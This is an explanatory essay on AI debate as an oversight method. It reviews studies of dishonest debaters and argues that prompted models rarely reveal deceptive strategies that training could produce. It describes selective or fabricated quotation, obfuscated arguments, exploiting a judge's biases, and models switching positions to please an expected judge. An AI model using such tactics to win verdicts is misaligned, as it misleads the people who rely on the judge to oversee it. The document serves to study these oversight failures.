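# Dishonest debate strategies that prompted language models rarely discover

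## AI debate and the difference between prompting and training a debater

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two copies of a capable model argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the winning copy earns a reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. In its version of the game, both debaters receive a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater plays only to win.

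Debate relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, but one of their examples shows why they expected it to. Suppose a debater lies about how many primes lie below a very large number. The judge cannot count them, but the opponent can ask for separate counts of the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too. The opponent names that half, the liar has to split it again, and this continues down to a single number, which the judge can test. The example assumes that the opponent knows which half is false. Irving and colleagues also give results from complexity theory, which they call analogies only. If both debaters played perfectly, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks could settle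 any question in the class PSPACE. The same judge checking one model's answer with no opponent could settle only questions in NP, roughly those whose answers have a short proof.

"AI safety via debate" proposes the game as a training procedure, whereas much of the later work simply asks existing models to debate. The debaters play many games, and an algorithm adjusts their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) based on the verdicts. In self-play, one model plays both debaters and learns from both roles. After training, the debates can stop, and a user can just take the model's opening answer. The debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the same one, and the hope is that at equilibrium both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper includes a section on the worry that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to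 deceive.

### One debate, from question to reward

Many experiments with language models have used questions about stories. In an invented example, Ilse keeps a harbour light, and one night she puts the lamp out. The question is why she did it. One debater argues for the true answer, that she wanted to stop a customs boat from finding the channel. The other argues for the false answer, that she had run out of oil.

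The format here follows *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), three rounds, and a limit of 150 words per speech. Both debaters have the whole story, while the judge has only the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters write. This design, called information asymmetry, stands in for a gap in ability, because researchers who lack a superhuman debater can still give the debaters more information than the judge. A tool marks quotations that match the story word for word, and the judge is told to trust only those.

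In the first round, the dishonest side quotes Ilse saying "The oil is all but gone", and the tool marks the quotation as verified because those words appear in the story. The honest side quotes a line about the customs boat waiting outside the harbour. Each debater then reads the other's speech. In the second round, the honest side replies that Ilse says this to an inspector the next morning, and quotes the narrator: "She rolled the full barrel back behind the stove." The dishonest side has seen this line in the story and expects it, so it says that the barrel held water. In the last round, the honest side points out that no quotation supports the claim about water, and the judge chooses the answer about the customs boat.

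An evaluation ends once the experimenter has recorded the judge's verdict as correct, but training must also turn the verdict into a number. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained debaters on mathematics problems and polled the judge eight times per debate. The first debater's reward was the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the second debater's was 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes went to the honest side in Ilse's case, the honest debater would receive 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. The algorithm then makes the kinds of speech that received higher rewards more probable and those that received lower rewards less probable, while the judge's weights stay the same.

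That calculation does not use the story. If the honest side had overlooked the barrel and lost six votes to two, the same calculation would have strengthened the habit of quoting a character's lie as if the narrator had confirmed it.

### Who picks the side

Most debate experiments assign one debater the false answer, as in the oil example. Irving and colleagues did this in their first test, reasoning that if an honest player beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy and a fully trained debater would find it. Some training runs also assigned answers. Kenton and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that earlier work such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave debaters the wrong answer half the time.

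The usual comparison condition, consultancy, also assigns sides. One model argues to the judge with no opponent, and the judge may ask it questions. Experimenters run it once with the model arguing for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges were 76%, 54% and 48% accurate in the same conditions.

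The gap between debate and consultancy somewhat overstates debate's advantage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) notes that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because half the consultants are assigned a false answer to argue for. The paper therefore also examines cases where the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen anyway. On questions about a text the judge could not see, that choice was right 88% of the time. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally well whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge caught far more of the wrong choices but trusted the right ones slightly less.

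Recent training work mostly replaces the pair of rival answers with a proposer, who offers a solution, and a critic, who attacks it. The proposer isn't assigned a false answer, but the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is correct and rejecting it is a mistake. The 2026 DeepMind team tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another that told it to make the strongest case against them, but the critic's payoff was 1 − *r* with both. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the protocol can be working correctly even when the critic lies, because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. The dishonest side of a debate is therefore whichever side defends a false answer or attacks a correct one, regardless of what the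 model believes.

### Three ways to obtain a dishonest debater

The easiest way to make a model argue for an assigned answer is to write an instruction such as "Argue that Ilse ran out of oil, and be convincing." This changes the text the model reads but not its weights. The result is a prompted debater, which lies in whatever way the model already lies on request. The models in the two 2024 studies had also been trained in ways that favour honesty, and both teams list this as a limitation.

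In best-of-N sampling, the experimenter prompts the model for N candidate speeches, has the judge or a stand-in score them, and keeps the top one. Khan and colleagues used up to 16 candidates. In the 2024 DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues drew four and had the debater model pick the most persuasive. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that uses the method as a cheap substitute for training, sampled 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This takes about 52,500 model calls, or roughly $500, per question. Selection on this scale can raise a debater's win rate by more than 20 percentage points. But every candidate comes from the same unchanged model, and nothing that wins on one question carries over to the next. Arcadia Alignment says it therefore cannot study "universal judge-hacking", meaning tricks that work on a judge whatever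 the question.

Training changes a debater's weights, so a way of arguing that wins on one problem becomes slightly more likely on others. The next batch of debates starts from the updated model, and after many such steps the debater may produce speeches that the original model would almost never have produced. It can learn to deceive without being instructed to, because the verdicts can reward deception. The 2024 DeepMind study acknowledges that this limits its own results, because the properties that matter are those of the equilibria that training would reach, and prompted debates provide little evidence about them.

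The first debate experiment doesn't fit any of these categories, because its liar was a search algorithm. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over a handwritten digit that the judge could not see, taking turns to reveal one bright pixel at a time, six in all. For each move, the programs ran 10,000 simulated continuations against the actual judge, and the liar got credit if any of the nine possible false labels won. The honest side still won 88.9% of the time, whereas the judge alone identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s, such as a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This is probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest side could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. Revealing six pixels is very different from arguing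 in natural language, but this liar had optimised against its judge, and it found lies that the rules prevented the honest side from rebutting.

### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Accuracy can mean two things in debate experiments. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth, while proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, whatever the judge decides. When debaters are assigned their answers, only judge accuracy is informative, because the assignment already fixes how often each debater is right.

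In a debate between a proposer and a critic, proposer accuracy and judge accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a proposer solves 80 problems out of 100, and the critic persuades the judge to reject all 20 wrong solutions and 70 of the right ones. Proposer accuracy is 80%, which is good for a user who sees only the proposals. Judge accuracy is 30%, and the critic wins most of its debates by deception or bluster. A judge who accepted every solution without evaluating it would score 80%.

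To avoid rewarding that kind of judge, the 2026 DeepMind team tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for how often the judge accepts and rejects both true and false answers. It runs from −1 to 1. The lazy judge scores 0 by convention, and the bullied one scores about 0.17. The team treats a fall in this number during training as a sign that a debater is exploiting the judge. Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, treats proposer accuracy as the measure that ultimately matters, because the purpose of training is to produce a proposer that gives right answers. Proposer accuracy alone isn't enough for studying dishonest strategies, because it can stay high while the critic learns to lie.

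### Strategies that may need a search

Three strategies look especially useful to a debater that has learned to win when arguing the dishonest side. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate, so the opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to show where the argument fails. Fabricated or misleading quotation gives the judge false evidence about a text, either by inventing words or, as with Ilse's remark to the inspector, by quoting real ones out of context. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, such as a weakness for long or emphatic speeches.

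One of these strategies may be missing from a set of prompted debates because it is hard to use. The opponent may expose it, or the model may be unable to build it well enough to fool anyone. That would support the claim that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. The strategy may instead be missing because the model argued in its usual way and no process rewarded it for trying anything else, in which case the debates measured only its habits. Training a debater on verdicts should help distinguish these explanations, because training should rarely produce a strategy that is hard to use but should bring out an untried one that wins debates.

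## What prompted models do when assigned the false side

Much of the evidence on how prompted debaters lie comes from two studies published in 2024. Their debaters, among them GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro 1.5, are several generations old, so the win rates are mainly of historical interest. The transcripts are more useful, because both teams reviewed debates that the judge got wrong and tried to work out why the lie succeeded.

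### How often the false side won

In the main human trial run by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides of 47 questions about stories, and 21 people judged. The false side won 12% of the debates, and about 24% when GPT-4-Turbo also served as the judge. Even when given the whole story, GPT-4-Turbo picked the false answer 7.5% of the time.

The team chose questions with a clear answer that was hard to guess. Everyone who had unlimited time with the story answered correctly, but fewer than half of the readers who had only 45 seconds did. The false answer was the one that readers had picked as the best distractor.

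The same team ran a tournament between 20 debaters, all variants of four models, on 291 questions. They used Elo, the chess system for estimating a player's strength from wins and losses, to give each debater one rating for arguing for correct answers and another for arguing for incorrect ones. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and the gap was wider for the more persuasive debaters.

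All of these debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't read. Kenton and colleagues also tested debate without that advantage. They had Gemini Pro 1.5 argue both sides in nine tasks of 128 questions each, and in six of those tasks the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The six covered school mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science, general exam questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and college questions with images.

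On the five text-only tasks, whether debate helped depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 judged more accurately after a debate than when it answered alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5 both did worse after a debate. In earlier tests by Khan and colleagues with GPT-4 in every role, debate also did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than the best way of asking the model directly. In these cases the debaters talked the judge out of more right answers than wrong ones.

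All five debaters that Kenton and colleagues rated did better arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, especially on the tasks without a hidden text. Part of that advantage may come from how the team built the questions. They generally reduced multiple-choice questions to the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, which will often be less tempting than the best wrong answer. For the logic task, they made the false argument by negating statements in the correct one.

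It's also unclear how much of the advantage came from refutation, which the theory of debate relies on. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant change in judge accuracy. On the story questions, Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second. If honest debaters were winning by exposing lies, accuracy should rise once they have a chance to reply. They may instead have won mostly because arguing for the truth made their opening speeches better.

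### What the successful lies looked like

For each of the 161 wrong verdicts in their human trial, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. Going by the error rates, about 57 came from debates and the rest from consultancies. A verdict could have more than one cause.

The honest side chose its quotations badly in 67% of the debates it lost. Often the story contained a line that would have settled the question or disproved one of the dishonest side's claims, but the honest debater never used it. Sometimes it repeated quotations from earlier rounds. In 26% of the lost debates it failed to answer its opponent's arguments adequately, and in 25% the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence. Invalid logic by the judge contributed to only 2%.

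The team describes the lying most fully for consultancy, where the dishonest consultant mainly quoted lines that seemed to support its answer and left out the ones that would have refuted it. In 74% of the consultancies that misled a judge, the judge had tried and failed to get the missing evidence. In 14%, the judge accepted the consultant's answer even though the consultant had given no plausible evidence.

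Selective quotation is a simple way to lie, and an opponent who knows the story can answer it by quoting the missing line, such as the one about the full barrel in the example of Ilse and the harbour light. In a high share of the debates that the honest side lost, it had chosen its quotations badly. This suggests that the dishonest side won because its opponent didn't find the missing line, not because the lie was especially clever.

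The dishonest side had no text to quote from, so it needed other methods. Kenton and colleagues analysed 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 from the logic task and 12 from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. On the logic task, 11 of the 12 errors came from the judge's faulty reasoning. The honest side had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this.

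The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. Six of the 12 questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest side won by interpreting them in a way that suited its answer. In two more, it got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. The honest side debated poorly in two others, the judge made a logical error in one, and the last needed outside information that the judge didn't have.

### Speeches that give the lie away

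Both teams studied lies that had worked. Many other lies failed because the debater gave itself away. Khan and colleagues describe this as self-defeating behaviour, in which a model assigned a false answer concedes to its opponent or points out an error it has just put into its own argument. They found concessions much more common on the false side, even when the prompt told the model not to concede.

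When the dishonest debater concedes, the judge learns which answer is right. This raises judge accuracy but doesn't show that debate works. The team points out that if the dishonest debater conceded every time, the judge would score 100% and the method would still be useless.

They gave the dishonest side its own prompt, with tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy went up, which could have been mistaken for evidence that debate works, but they found that the debater was usually admitting that it was defending the incorrect answer. They settled on giving both sides the same prompt.

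Rewording part of a consultant's prompt also led to concessions on an extra 3% of the questions. Concessions became more common when a second model criticised a draft speech, because the false side could not always meet the critic's demands. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused, on ethical grounds, to revise its speech.

Khan and colleagues made the dishonest model concede less often on story questions by repeating its assigned answer, adding a message in which it appeared to accept its side, and using the best distractor as the false answer. Long stories contain many lines that seem to fit a wrong answer. Benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, gave the dishonest model much less material to support its answer, and changes to the prompt did not stop it from conceding. The team recommends story questions for debate research partly for this reason, so their main results come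 from a setting chosen in part because models would lie in it.

A small follow-up project in spring 2024 addressed self-defeating speeches on abstract algebra questions from MMLU. Its premise was that nearly all the models in the original study had training that discouraged deception, so arguing for the truth might have looked easier than it would be against a willing liar. GPT-4 still gave self-defeating speeches by default when instructed not to deviate from its assigned answer.

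Describing the task differently worked much better. The new prompts presented the answer as incorrect and asked GPT-4 what mistakes could have led to it. GPT-4 then picked one mistake and wrote a full solution containing it, in the manner of a confident student. Self-defeating speeches almost disappeared, so GPT-4 clearly could write a wrong proof without admitting it was wrong. The project did not test these solutions in debates against an honest opponent, so it's unknown whether they would have fooled a judge.

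### Arguing against a prior belief

A model assigned a false answer may believe it, in which case defending it isn't lying. When Kenton and colleagues asked Gemini Pro 1.5 directly, it chose the wrong answer on 16% of the text questions without a hidden source and 29% of the image questions. On those questions, the "dishonest" debater argued for the answer the model itself had chosen, and the honest debater argued against it.

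Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to isolate belief by measuring it before the debates and using questions with no agreed correct answer. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and they took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then paraphrased the questions and dropped any on which a model gave inconsistent answers, leaving 145. The models debated one another on these, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

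Before some of the debates, one model could choose its side. When the prompt described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's belief, such as a vindictive person for a model that had put duty above retribution, the model often switched to the side that judge would favour. Models rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge, and the difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). The description was false, since the actual judge had instructions to stay objective, but the result shows that these models would readily abandon a belief if they expected it to lose them the verdict.

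The team also compared debates in which the models spoke at the same time with ones in which they took turns. When they took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. Kenton and colleagues had found that taking turns did not significantly change judge accuracy. Both findings could be true if speaking second helps a debater equally whether the assigned answer is true or false.

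All four models in the paper had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. The size of the gap didn't depend on the debater's skill. When the models took turns, it was fairly small for o3, the strongest debater, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weakest, while GPT-4o did much worse when arguing against its beliefs. For scale, o3 had an overall rating of 110.7 in simultaneous debates and Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, which implies that o3 would win about 64% of debates between them.

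The last main finding is at odds with the paper's title. The team gave GPT-5-chat pairs of speeches by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the speeches against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant for all four models. Those speeches also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with people, for whom lying takes more effort and often produces more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far this applies to AI systems.

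A simpler explanation may be that the judge, Haiku, already had an opinion. In simultaneous debates, it gave 24 verdicts on each question and on average chose the same side in 84.5% of them, whichever model was arguing for it. Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs mattered a good deal. Some dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, had an answer that most models would probably favour. If Haiku usually shared the debaters' beliefs, a model arguing against its own belief was also arguing against Haiku's, and could lose even if it gave the better speech.

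Each model argued both sides, which makes the comparison between models fair but doesn't remove this overlap. The authors conclude that their results support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the overlap makes that support look fairly weak.

### Three explanations for a poor lie

A model may argue badly for a false answer because its honesty training makes it reluctant, because it lacks the skill to build a convincing falsehood, or because the answer is hard to defend. Further training could reduce the model's reluctance or improve its skill, but an answer that is hard to defend would probably remain so.

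The models in the two 2024 studies got their honesty training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards responses that people rate highly. Developers use it partly to encourage honesty. Khan and colleagues say that models trained this way tend to start out good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for incorrect ones. In line with this, when the team used best-of-N sampling to select persuasive speeches, dishonest consultants improved more than honest ones, although in debates the same kind of sampling favoured the truth.

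All three studies had the same model argue both sides, so the honest side did not have a better debater. But this design can't separate the three explanations, because moving a model from the true answer to the false one simultaneously changes whether it has to deceive, what kind of argument it has to write and how much good evidence it has.

Letting the model choose its side removes the need to deceive, but it also means the model argues for wrong answers only on questions it misjudged. Kenton and colleagues found that a consultant misled judges more often when it had chosen the wrong answer itself than when the experimenters had assigned it one. One would expect this if honesty training weakens deliberate lies, since a model that has chosen a wrong answer is arguing sincerely. But the team suspects the reason is that these questions were harder than average, and the comparison can't rule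 that out.

The algebra project is better designed to answer the narrower question of why models concede. It changed the instructions but kept the same model and the same kind of false answer, and the concessions nearly vanished. This suggests that models concede because they are reluctant to argue for the false answer, at least for GPT-4 on those problems. On story questions, using the best distractor helped, which suggests that the quality of the false answer also matters.

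A more direct test would be to run the same debates with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not to be honest or harmless. If its lies won much more often than those of an ordinary model of similar ability, honesty training would probably explain the difference. Khan and colleagues expected such models to make better debaters on exam-style questions, and Kenton and colleagues suggested repeating their study with one, but neither study included this test. The test also wouldn't settle the question of skill, because a helpful-only model has had no practice at winning debates, which would require training on verdicts.

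### What the studies counted

None of the three studies was designed to count obfuscated arguments. The closest figure is from Khan and colleagues, who judged that 9% of the lost debates in their human trial, or about five, were hard to follow even for an attentive judge. But a confusing debate is different from an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can locate. On the logic task in the other 2024 study, the honest side often located the flaw.

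Khan and colleagues checked quotations against the stories and found that GPT-4-Turbo fabricated fewer than Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo did. They broke down the counts by model, but not by whether the debater was defending the true or the false answer.

They also measured several of their judges' biases, including a preference for longer speeches, and then set strict word limits so that debaters couldn't benefit from that preference. The limits were sensible for their purposes, but they mean that the debates can't show how often a debater would have tried to exploit it. The closest thing to a count of appeals to a judge's bias is the choice of sides in the study by Carro and colleagues, where prompted models adapted to the judge quite readily once they had a description of it.

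The claim that prompted debaters rarely use these strategies is therefore based mostly on transcripts that people read to find out why the judge had made a mistake, not to look for the strategies. They analysed about 57 lost debates in one study and 24 in the other. If a strategy appeared in one lost debate in fifty, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that none of these transcripts contained it.

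## Why sampling from a prompted model misses winning strategies

A dishonest strategy is harder to find in debate transcripts when the model rarely uses it. Suppose a prompted debater uses the strategy in a fraction *p* of its dishonest speeches. If each debate contains one dishonest speech and the debates are independent, the probability of seeing the strategy at least once in *n* debates is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a strategy that appears once in a thousand speeches, 300 debates give only about a 26% chance of seeing it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 debates.

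Never seeing the strategy is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. If *p* were 1%, 300 debates would miss the strategy about 5% of the time, so finding nothing rules out, at 95% confidence, only values of *p* above about 1%. If the strategy appeared in one speech in 200, 22% of such experiments would miss it.

Reading only the debates that the judge got wrong makes the search more efficient, because winning strategies are overrepresented among them. Khan and colleagues read about 57 such debates out of roughly 475, so they had about a 38% chance of coming across a strategy that appears in one of every thousand debates and always wins. The real chance was probably lower, because the debates covered only 47 questions and a strategy may suit some questions much better than others.

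### What best-of-N sampling adds

Best-of-N sampling searches N speeches at a time instead of one. Suppose the one-in-a-thousand strategy always gets the judge's top score. The debater then uses it whenever at least one candidate contains it, which for N = 20 happens with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The strategy would appear in about six of 300 debates, so an experimenter would almost certainly see it at least once. But for a strategy that appears once in a million speeches, the chance of seeing it in 300 debates would be only about 0.6%.

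Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out exactly how best-of-N selection changes a model's output probabilities, assuming that no two outputs get the same score. For a given speech, let *F* be the probability that one random draw scores no higher than the speech, and *G* the probability that it scores lower. Best-of-N then produces that speech with probability *F*ᴺ − *G*ᴺ. The first term is the chance that none of the N draws beats the speech, and the second is the chance that all of them score lower. The speech's original probability is *F* − *G*, and *F*ᴺ − *G*ᴺ is never more than N times that. Best-of-20 can therefore make a speech at most 20 times as likely as it was before.

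Researchers often measure how far a method has moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the natural logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, averaged over the new model's outputs and measured in nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence for best-of-N is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which several earlier papers had given as its exact value. In one of their examples, a model has only two possible answers, which are equally likely. Its divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

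Best-of-20 sampling can shift the distribution of speeches by at most about 2.05 nats. Making a one-in-a-thousand strategy account for half of all speeches requires at least 2.76 nats, so best-of-20 can't do it under any scoring rule. In practice N would have to be close to 700, because much of the shift comes from choosing among ordinary speeches.

### Searching through instructions

Plain sampling shows how a model behaves before training, and best-of-N sampling gives some idea of how training would first change it. Experimenters can also let a model learn from text without changing its weights. They can show it the transcripts and verdicts of its earlier debates and ask it to do better, or have an algorithm rewrite the prompt and keep the versions that win more often.

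These methods can go well beyond what ordinary sampling finds, because a one-sentence instruction can make a model consistently do something it would otherwise do rarely. But a person or model must first think of the strategy and describe it. A trick that works only because of an obscure quirk in the judge would be hard to find this way. Learning from text in the prompt is also a different process from updating weights, so the two may not arrive at the same strategies.

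### How training builds on a small advantage

Reinforcement learning can make a rare strategy common by accumulating small gains. If a training run plays 512 debates per step, the one-in-a-thousand strategy comes up about once every two steps. Suppose each step adds 0.1 to the strategy's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which raises its odds by about 10%. The log-odds start at about −6.9 and reach zero after about 69 steps, when the debater uses the strategy in half of its speeches. An observer would notice little for much of that time, since the strategy appears in only about 1% of speeches after 23 steps and 9% after 46.

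This is an idealisation. A real run can't directly reinforce the strategy in steps where no speech uses it, which would be about 60% of steps at the start. If the log-odds rise only in the other steps, the strategy takes about 80 steps to appear in half of all speeches. The size of each increase also depends on the learning rate, how many speeches in the batch used the strategy, and how much better they did than the rest. An opponent that is also learning may learn to counter the strategy before it spreads.

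Many training methods also subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, so a larger β keeps the two closer together. Beirami and colleagues give the standard solution, in which the best achievable model's probabilities are found by multiplying each output's original probability by *e* to the power *r*/β, where *r* is the output's reward, and then rescaling the results to add up to one.

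Suppose ordinary speeches each win half of the judge's votes (*r* = 0.5) and the one-in-a-thousand strategy wins them all (*r* = 1). The strategy would then appear in about 96% of speeches with β = 0.05 and about 13% with β = 0.1. With β = 0.2, it would appear in only 1.2%, less than with best-of-20. Whether training produces the strategy much more often than sampling therefore depends partly on how closely the developer keeps the model to its starting point.

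### Strategies that pay before they are complete

Language models give almost any string of words some probability, so in principle, under this formula even an extremely unlikely speech could become common. But the formula describes the best possible outcome, and training can only reinforce speeches the model produces. A strategy that starts with a probability near zero has to develop from something more common.

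Suppose a strategy combines four habits, each of which appears independently in 1% of speeches. All four appear together once in 100 million speeches. At 512 speeches per step, training would need about 195,000 steps on average to sample the combination once. But if each habit wins the debater a few extra verdicts by itself, each can grow separately. With the same increase of 0.1 per step, each habit reaches half of all speeches after about 46 steps, and by then one speech in 16 contains all four. Training can therefore reach a strategy that the original model would almost never have produced.

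Training is also limited in what it is likely to find, because it favours strategies whose early, partial forms already win verdicts. Emphatic language is a plausible example. If confidence slightly sways a judge, a critic that calls a proof "incomplete" does a little better than one that calls it "unclear", and a critic that calls it "worthless" may do better still. Training can therefore reach the stronger language in small steps.

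A debater may not be able to learn planned obfuscation gradually. If it hides the flaw in its argument poorly, its opponent has something to point to. If these early attempts lose more often than ordinary speeches, training will push the debater away from the strategy before it gets good at it. But an argument that is just longer and more tangled than usual may already make errors harder to find, so the debater could improve gradually after all. This is reasoning about how training works, not an experimental finding. It predicts that trained debaters will exploit a judge's biases before they learn to construct obfuscated arguments.

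### Best-of-N sampling for both debaters

Arcadia Alignment has tested how much selection alone can achieve when both sides of a debate use it. For every pairing of a solution and a critique, the judge estimates the probability that the solution is correct. Arcadia's method then weights the 50 critiques of each solution as best-of-N would, favouring those that lower the judge's estimate, and takes the weighted average of the estimates as that solution's value. Finally, it weights the 50 solutions the same way, but favouring high values, and calculates how often the selected solution is correct.

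The weights depend only on the candidates' ranks, so the team can adjust the pressure on either debater without drawing new samples. With 50 candidates, best-of-10 picks the top-ranked one about 18% of the time.

In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters with its reasoning switched off, and Qwen3.6-35B judged each solution with a one-word answer. The 28 questions included programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and miniF2F theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. The team chose questions that Sonnet could solve, but in no more than 60% of its attempts. It repeated the main comparison on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet solved sometimes but not always, and found similar trends.

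When the team optimised the proposer directly against the judge, with no critic, proposer accuracy on ARC rose by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, the proposer won more often as the number of candidates (N) increased, but its solutions became less accurate because the selection overfitted to the judge, favouring wrong solutions that the judge mistook for correct ones. Some of the judge's mistakes were therefore common enough to exploit with 20 candidates or fewer, and an experimenter can discover weaknesses of that kind without training a model.

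Adding a critic reduced the overfitting on LiveCodeBench and Lean, even when the critic was a prompted model with no selection. Letting the proposer reply to the critic raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC but lowered it on Lean. To check whether the extra text alone explained these gains, the team gave a lone proposer a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest debates. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

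Optimising the critic did not significantly change proposer accuracy. This doesn't fit the theory of debate, which predicts that a stronger opponent makes lying harder, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Its estimates became noisier as selection got stronger, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that the proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a better critic to matter. The average also hid differences between questions. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, selection helped by finding critiques that identified a specific input on which the program failed. On at least one other problem, no critique did this, and selection made the proposer less accurate.

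One of those critiques also shows what is rewarded when critiques are selected by a judge's score. A proposer gave a wrong formula for the average number of moves a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In a weak critique, the critic calculated 6 moves for a network with two arms of length one and conceded that the formula also gave 6. The judge still put the solution's chance of being correct at 59%. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 moves for the same network, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

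Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the number that convinced the judge was wrong. The right answer is 5, because the walk takes one move to reach the first tip, one to return to the centre and, on average, three more to reach the other tip. The critique's verdict was still right, since the formula does fail on this network.

The method also tends to miss rare strategies. A strategy that appears once in a thousand samples has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a pool of 50 solutions. Training could gradually reinforce a phrase that slightly raises the judge's score on every question, but selection cannot. Arcadia Alignment plans to study such exploits by comparing its results with full training runs.

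Some evidence suggests that best-of-N is still a useful guide. Arcadia Alignment cites Gao and colleagues, who found that accuracy and win rate follow a similar curve under best-of-N and reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning goes further along it. If the same holds in debate, best-of-N can show whether extra optimisation is starting to help or hurt, although the team cautions that the correspondence is less straightforward with two players.

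### Prompting and training for political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measures the persuasive effects of prompting and further training. It reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. The models tried to move people towards an assigned position, and the researchers measured the effect on a 100-point agreement scale, relative to a control group. No opponent replied to the model, so the setting resembles consultancy more than debate.

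The paper by Hackenburg and colleagues reports that post-training, meaning further adaptation of a model after its initial training, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, compared with 27% for prompting. The 27% figure comes from an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points, while a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.34. The 51% figure matches the supplement's result for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points.

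However, the 51% came from best-of-N sampling with a trained scorer, and the persuader's weights did not change. The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the scorer picked one.

In another condition, the team did update the persuader's weights, training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added only 0.26 points, which was not significant (p = 0.23), possibly because some conversations look persuasive when the person was just easy to persuade, and imitating them copies a style that had little to do with the result. Neither condition rewarded the persuader for its own successes over repeated updates, so the experiments don't show what reinforcement learning would have done.

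The 51% is also the best case. Across the two open models tested this way, selection added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3, about 32%. Across commercial models, it added 0.63 points to 9.8, about 6%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models give more consistent replies, which gives the scorer less to choose from. If so, best-of-N may understate what training could do for the most heavily trained models, because it can only exploit the variation that remains in their replies.

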